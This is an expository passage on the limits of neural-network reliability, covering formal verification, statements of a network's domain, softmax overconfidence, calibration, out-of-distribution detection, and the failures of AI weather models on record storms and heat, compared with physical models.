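Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a way to deal with the small errors that spoiled the shorter proofs of Gross and colleagues. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and techniques called renormalisation help them work out which details they can ignore at a given scale. Greenspan and colleagues want similar techniques for networks, with a bound on how much the ignored details can affect the result. With such bounds, a proof would no longer need to assume the worst about every small deviation. But the paper is a research agenda, and its aim is guarantees "or at least diagnostics". Nobody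 has shown that large networks separate into scales as neatly as a gas does.

Even an unlimited verifier would need a formally defined property to verify. A computer can't check that "the network says 'dog' for every picture of a dog", because nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a dog. Anyone who had such a definition could use it instead of the network. Local robustness avoids this problem by taking one label from a person and assuming that the label stays correct under tiny changes to the input. The ACAS Xu engineers could compare their network with the original table, and Gross and colleagues had a task that takes one line to define.

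For text, even deciding which inputs count as close is difficult. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* calls a full mathematical definition of robustness for text an open problem. One set of problems in the competition uses paraphrases in place of such a definition. A language model turns a sentence and several paraphrases of it, such as different ways of asking whether a chatbot is human, into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contains those lists. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

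This objection is weaker for properties that can be checked without knowing the right answer. Another set of problems in the competition concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid. Any valid solution must obey the laws of physics and stay within the equipment's ratings, so a verifier can check that, for every demand close to a chosen one, the predictions break these limits by at most a small amount. Such a proof doesn't show that the network found the best solution.

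## Stating where a network applies

The proofs for the collision-avoidance networks hold for stated ranges of distance, angle and speed, so an engineer can tell whether an encounter falls within them. A user of the pendulum formula can likewise check the swing angle with a protractor. The developer of the cat-and-dog classifier would like to publish a similar condition, such as "only for photographs of a whole animal in daylight". But nobody has a list of the features the classifier responds to, so she can't tell whether daylight matters or whether she has left out something more important.

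### Named and unnamed features

Some other methods of machine learning avoid this problem. Logistic regression multiplies a few measured quantities by coefficients, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability. Suppose a vet's computer separates cats from dogs by their weight $w$ in kilograms:

$$\Pr[\text{dog}]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(w-8)}} .$$

The model gives a 10 kg animal a probability of 0.73 and a 400 kg horse a probability so close to 1 that an ordinary computer rounds it to 1. So this model can be as overconfident as any network. But the developer can state that the animals in the training data weighed between 2 and 60 kg, and anyone with a scale can check whether a new animal is in that range before using the prediction.

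A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests such as "heavier than 12 kg?". Scorzato notes that forests, unlike logistic regression, depend on random details of the training. Two forests may therefore classify the same animal differently, but both use only named features, so their domain is just as easy to state.

Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that even a linear model too large for anyone to take in remains interpretable, because each coefficient belongs to a named quantity. Raising that quantity while the others stay fixed always moves the prediction in the same direction. In a network, by contrast, a unit often responds to a mixture of unrelated things, and a single weight may have no meaning. A developer could still record the range of every unit's values during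 training and reject photographs that produce values outside those ranges. A computer could check this condition, but a photographer couldn't use it to decide which pictures to take.

Tools that explain a network's outputs can suggest conditions on where it applies. If one shows that the classifier relies on fur, the developer might exclude hairless breeds. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* argues that even a faithful explanation describes only the network, and that claims about the phenomenon need outside evidence. Here, that would mean testing the classifier on hairless animals.

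She could also describe how people collected the data, including the camera, the distance and the animal shelter. Scorzato regards this as the least a developer should specify, but it's hard to know which details to include. For example, a developer could easily have left out the type of camera, but the eye-disease networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested behaved less consistently on images from an unfamiliar type.

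Listing the range of every pixel works badly too. Suppose the training set has 1,000 examples, and the features are independent and can take any value. A new example from the same source then has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the training range of a given feature. With five features, about 1% of ordinary new examples fall outside at least one range. With 784 features, 79% do. Real pixels are neither independent nor unlimited, so the figure for photographs would differ. The check would still miss the horse, because its pixels can all have values within the training ranges. More generally, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that interpolation and extrapolation are hard to tell apart in input spaces this large.

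Developers can build some background science into a network instead. Kieval's example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its architecture encourages the estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, as real distances must. Kieval argues that constraints like this give scientists some reason to think the learned features reflect real structure. That is a reason to expect the network to work on new proteins, but it doesn't show which proteins the network will fail on.

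### From scores to probabilities

A user with no condition to check on the input may look at the network's confidence in its output. A classifier with $K$ classes produces a score $f_k$ for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1}+\dots+e^{f_K}} .$$

With scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Their sum is 11.11, so "cat" gets $7.39/11.11=0.67$.

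| Scores for cat, dog, fox | Softmax output |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| −98, −99, −100 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 |

Softmax's output depends only on the differences between the scores. The second row might come from a photograph of a car, which matches none of the classes, but no softmax output can represent this. The third row multiplies the first row's scores by five, which brings the probability of one class close to 1.

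Something like this multiplication happens far from the training data, where a network built from $\max(z,0)$, or ReLU, becomes linear along any straight line. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain why in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The network's linear pieces are convex and finite in number, and a straight line can't return to a convex piece after leaving it, so it ends in one last piece. There the differences between scores grow in proportion to the distance, and the highest softmax output approaches 1. This holds in almost every direction, unless two classes have exactly the same slopes in that piece. If all the scores are divided by a constant, the highest output still approaches 1, but farther from the data.

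The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that reads digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Many of the images then exceeded the maximum brightness, but when the researchers cut the values back to the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

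A radial basis function network does not have this defect. Each of its scores is a sum of terms that shrink with the distance from a training example, so far from all the examples, every score is close to zero and each class gets a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues described finding a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

### What calibration covers

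A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 90% of the photographs that it gives a 0.9 probability of showing a dog should show one. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. If half of the photographs show dogs, a program that always answers 0.5 is calibrated, even though its answers don't help identify which photographs show dogs.

Developers usually measure calibration by grouping test photographs with similar predicted probabilities, then averaging the gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency across the groups. If a network is overconfident, they can divide its scores by a constant chosen to close this gap on held-out data.

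Rare inputs have little effect on the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test photographs show unusual breeds, and the classifier is 99% confident about each but right only half the time. If it is perfectly calibrated on the rest, these 50 photographs add only a quarter of a percentage point to the average gap. If a breeders' club uses the classifier, and a fifth of its photographs show these breeds, the gap rises to about ten points.

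Grefsrud and colleagues point out that measures of this kind are insensitive to outliers for the same reason. They also describe a conflict between calibration and caution. Where there are hardly any data, a cautious estimate should stay close to 0.5, but this bias prevents it from being perfectly calibrated. They therefore recommend judging calibration and caution separately. In their tests, most of the network methods were reasonably well calibrated on the test data but gave almost no uncertainty far outside the training data.

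### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector tries to recognise inputs that the network should not handle. Sicking and colleagues say that an accurate uncertainty estimate implicitly describes the network's domain, because the user withholds the prediction wherever the uncertainty is high. The simplest detector rejects an image if the network's highest softmax output is below some threshold.

Hein and colleagues tested this on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. They also tried training the network to give all classes equal probability on noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. In the table, an unfamiliar image counts as a mistake if the detector accepts it.

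| Images | Ordinary training: mean confidence | Ordinary training: accepted | Trained on noise: mean confidence | Trained on noise: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 95% | 0.95 | 95% |
| Noise | 0.83 | 82% | 0.10 | 0% |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 78% | 0.26 | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other kinds of object) | 0.76 | 72% | 0.76 | 71% |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 67% | 0.75 | 68% |

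The special training solved the problem for noise and greatly reduced it for house numbers. It made no real difference for the photographs of other objects and classrooms, which look more like the training images. A user is also much more likely to submit such photographs than noise.

A developer can control how often a detector rejects familiar images. She runs it on 9,999 fresh photographs of cats and dogs and places the threshold at the 500th lowest score. By the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction, a new photograph from that source has about a 5% chance of rejection. She can't similarly limit how often the detector accepts unfamiliar images, because that would require a random sample of everything unfamiliar. She can only measure that rate for particular collections of images, as Hein and colleagues did.

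Researchers have also trained a second network to flag unfamiliar or uncertain inputs. Scorzato objects that the user must then rely on the assumptions of both networks. But he also asks why this should be a problem for networks when physicists test their laws with instruments that rely on those same laws.

How well one method can check another depends on whether their errors are independent. A pendulum and a falling weight share few sources of error, so each is a good check on the other. A second network trained on the same photographs is likely to have the same gaps as the first. A light meter that warns of darkness would be a better check on the classifier, but it tests only one condition, which someone has to anticipate.

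### Storms left out of the training data

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between physical models and networks, because both predict the same quantities and their forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. A physical model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how each cell changes. A weather network learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days.

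In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how a network forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained the network FourCastNet on five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015, with five random seeds for each. They tested the resulting 25 networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 in Category 5, the strongest category. In ERA5, the pressure at the centre of such a storm falls below 970 hectopascals, compared with about 1,013 in average conditions.

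| Left out of the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Good, though the storms were somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About the same |
| All data with a tropical pressure below 988 (also a quarter) | Pressure hardly ever fell below 980 |
| The same, but only for the western Pacific | Worse than with all the data, but many Pacific storms fell well below 970 |
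| The same, but only for the North Atlantic | Worse than with all the data, but many Atlantic storms fell well below 970 |

The second row shows that having less data didn't cause the failure in the third. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm that was already very strong, the networks in the third row predicted that it would weaken. All the versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, whether or not they were trained on strong storms, so the usual measures of accuracy didn't reveal the problem.

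The forecasts also did not show that the storm was outside the networks' training range. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the networks trained without strong storms predicted a moderate one. A user who compared the predicted pressure with the training range would have found it only slightly outside, because the networks had wrongly predicted a weaker storm. Checking the starting conditions helps only if the storm is already unusually strong.

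Even defining the range takes knowledge of the weather. The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988, from storms outside the tropics. These didn't help, because such storms form differently and have a different relationship between pressure and wind. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. A useful domain for this network would therefore have to specify the kind of storm as well as its pressure.

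Sun and colleagues studied one network and one kind of extreme weather. They expect other networks to have the same limitation because those networks learn in a similar way, but haven't tested this.

### Record-breaking heat

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first version August 2025) compared several networks with HRES, the most detailed physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The study counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded every value for the same place and month in the data from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land, counting each grid cell and time separately.

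Across all the 2020 data, most of the networks predicted temperature better than HRES, and all of them predicted wind better. On record-breaking weather, HRES was better at almost every forecast length. The networks predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if there were a soft upper limit on their predictions.

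These records are easy to define in named quantities, but they don't give a practical rule for withholding forecasts. Fewer than one in a thousand temperatures in 2020 was a heat record, but with 244,450 land cells, an average of about 220 were setting one at any given time. A forecaster who withheld the global forecast whenever any cell was outside its past range would rarely publish a forecast.

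Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) later reached the opposite result for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They object that the networks in the earlier comparison were trained to predict an average. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the temperature will be 40 degrees, and otherwise it will be 35. The best forecast of the average is 36. If it reaches 40, this forecast is 4 degrees too low, even though the probabilities behind it were correct. HRES is a single simulation, so it doesn't smooth out extremes in this way.

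Wessel and colleagues instead compared WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, two networks that produce many possible forecasts, with ECMWF's set of 50 physical simulations for 2022. For heat records three days ahead, the networks' probabilities were 21% and 24% better than the simulations' on a standard score. For the same records, the table's first column gives the range over forecasts from half a day to five days ahead, and the second gives the result for three days ahead. The third row is the physical forecast after a statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019.

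| Forecast | Records hotter than every simulation | Actual records per record forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| Corrected physical model | 9–16% | 0.72 |

So the networks were well calibrated even for record heat, while the physical model predicted too few records and its corrected version too many.

The objection about averages doesn't explain all the earlier evidence. Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison using only cases where both HRES and a network had forecast a record. HRES was still more accurate, although an accurate average should have the smallest squared error when cases are selected using only the forecasts. Averaging can't explain Sun and colleagues' result either, because their networks all had the same training goal and differed only in their training data. But a local heat record is a much milder test than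 a storm stronger than any in the training data, since similar heat has often occurred elsewhere.

The comparison also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. Wessel and colleagues found that the networks clearly outperformed the physical model against the operational analysis, but the results were mixed with ERA5. The networks also did better against observations from 5,778 weather stations, though about half of the station records were still hotter than anything in their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physical model. The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say it doesn't rule out problems with extrapolation.

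### What physical laws add

Physical laws relate quantities to each other at strengths that nobody has observed. Away from the ground, the winds around a tropical storm approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV ,$$

where $V$ is the wind speed, $r$ the distance from the centre, $Z$ the height at which the air has a given pressure, $g$ the acceleration of a falling body, and $f$ a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. This balance follows from the conservation of momentum. At 50 km from the centre and 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 25 metres per second requires $Z$ to rise by 1.4 metres per kilometre. A wind of 50 metres per second requires 5.4. Someone who had seen only the weaker storm and assumed a proportional relationship would have expected 2.8.

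FourCastNet doesn't reproduce this balance within about 200 km of a storm's centre, even when its training data include strong storms. It can still predict the central pressure of these storms fairly well. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network failed mainly because its training data lacked strong storms, rather than because it didn't reproduce the balance. They doubt that enforcing the balance would be enough to fix the failure.

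Obeying physical laws doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. The physical simulations in 2022 obeyed them and still missed about two fifths of the heat records. Networks are often better than simulations where the training data contain enough similar cases, and they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons (2025)* found that the network Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical storms better than physical models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turn suddenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes? (2026)* examined 178 tropical storms and found that two operational networks outperformed ECMWF's physical simulations by more near the storms than over the globe as a whole.

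Sun and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, suggest using physical models to simulate extreme weather that has never happened and adding the simulations to the training data. Sun and colleagues caution that it isn't yet clear how to place an artificial storm in a realistic global atmosphere. If the approach works, a network could learn from storms stronger than any on record, but it would also learn the physical model's errors about them.
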